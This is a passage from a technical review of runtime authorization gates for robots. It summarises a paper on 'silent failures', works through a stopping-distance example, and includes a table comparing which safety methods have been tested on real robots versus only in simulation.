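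### What has run on real robots

Much of this work has not been tested on physical robots. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews research on *runtime authorization*, the decision whether to let a robot's proposed action go ahead. The paper, whose author runs a company called STATE16, looks at 11 areas and finds no system that covers the whole path from a model's proposal to the robot's motors.

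A complete gate would have to check whether the action suits the task, whether the robot's information about its surroundings is reliable, whether the action is physically possible and allowed in that place, and whether it will still be safe a few seconds later. It would also need a fallback and a record of its decision. Each existing method handles some of these requirements and tends to assume that the rest are met. For example, a safety filter that keeps a robot arm away from people usually assumes that their positions are known.

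Or's main concern is the *silent failure*, in which a robot carries on normally while acting on a false picture of the world. In one example, a warehouse robot travels at 1.2 metres per second. It takes 0.25 seconds to react, can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, and must keep a margin of 0.2 metres. It therefore needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

to stop safely. If something blocks its view and it can be sure of only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the gate should not let it continue at that speed, even though the instruction is harmless and the planner is confident.

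Or does not sort the research by where it was tested, but the studies above allow a rough comparison:

| Part of the decision | On real robots | Only in simulation or on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Asking when several actions seem plausible | Ren and colleagues tested an arm and a mobile robot | Plaut's theorems; asking during emergencies |
| Allowing only approved actions | Khalastchi describes several years of use | – |
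| Rejecting commands that break written rules | Sermanet and colleagues demonstrated it on a robot | Most of the ASIMOV questions |
| Finding hazards and enforcing contracts | Obi and colleagues report that it worked, without figures | All of SafeGate's measured results |
| Stopping when people come near | Hansen and Xu report it for a humanoid | – |
| Choosing between recovery and handing over | – | Cui and colleagues used generated images |
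| Making all the checks in one gate | – | Or defines what it would have to do |

Methods that limit a robot or make it wait have the best evidence from real robots. The choice between recovering and handing over control matters more once a pan is smoking, but it has been studied mainly with pictures.

Or also proposes three measures for a complete gate. The first is the share of unsafe actions that it stops or changes, and the second is the share of safe actions that it interrupts by mistake. The third counts only interventions made before the robot has committed to moving, since a correct decision is useless if it comes too late. These measures would make different gates much easier to compare. But all three start with an action that the robot has proposed, so a robot would not score worse for never proposing to switch off the hob.
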